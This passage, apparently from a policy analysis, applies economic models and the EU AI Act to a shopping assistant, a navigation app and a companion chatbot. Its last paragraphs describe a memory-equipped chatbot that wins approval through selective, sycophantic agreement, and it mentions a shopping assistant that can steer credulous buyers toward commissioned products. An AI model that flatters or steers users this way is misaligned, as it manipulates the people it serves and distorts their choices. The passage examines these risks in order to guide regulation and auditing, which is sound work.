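A shopping assistant would probably fail the first two tests, because a provider can change the assistant's instructions or commissions at any time without users knowing. Users can check a laptop's memory but not how long the laptop will last, and most buy one too rarely to learn from experience. The analyst should start with a cheap-talk model and treat the specifications as checkable claims. If users buy less after learning about the commission, some were probably credulous, and the model should allow for exploitation. A ban on false specifications and an audit of how recommended products turn out would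 be sensible whether or not users are credulous.

For a navigation app, the test of shared signals matters most, because drivers' journey times depend on one another's routes. Bayes correlated equilibrium is a good starting point if drivers understand how the app spreads traffic. If they don't, a model of learning from journey times may fit better, though drivers rarely find out how long the other route would have taken. Warnings about the app's motives would do little to prevent congestion. Showing drivers one another's recommendations could undo helpful traffic patterns as well as harmful ones. The duty to disclose AI may not apply, since the European Commission limits it to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, and an app that only displays routes doesn't offer one.

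A companion chatbot with memory adapts with every conversation, even if its weights are fixed. Users can't check its claims to have feelings, and the first result they see is how the conversation felt. If they also misjudge why it agrees with them, the best model to start with is a naive user who learns from approval. Telling such users that they are talking to an AI probably won't be enough, and a ban on false claims would still allow selective agreement. Training the model to be less sycophantic and limiting what it remembers would act directly on the feedback loop. An auditor should follow whole relationships over weeks, because each reply may look harmless on its own.

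The AI Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic situation. Loneliness alone would not qualify, but the general ban on manipulation could still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum says authorities should consider duration and cumulative effects when judging whether harm is significant, which would let them count damage that builds up over months of conversation.
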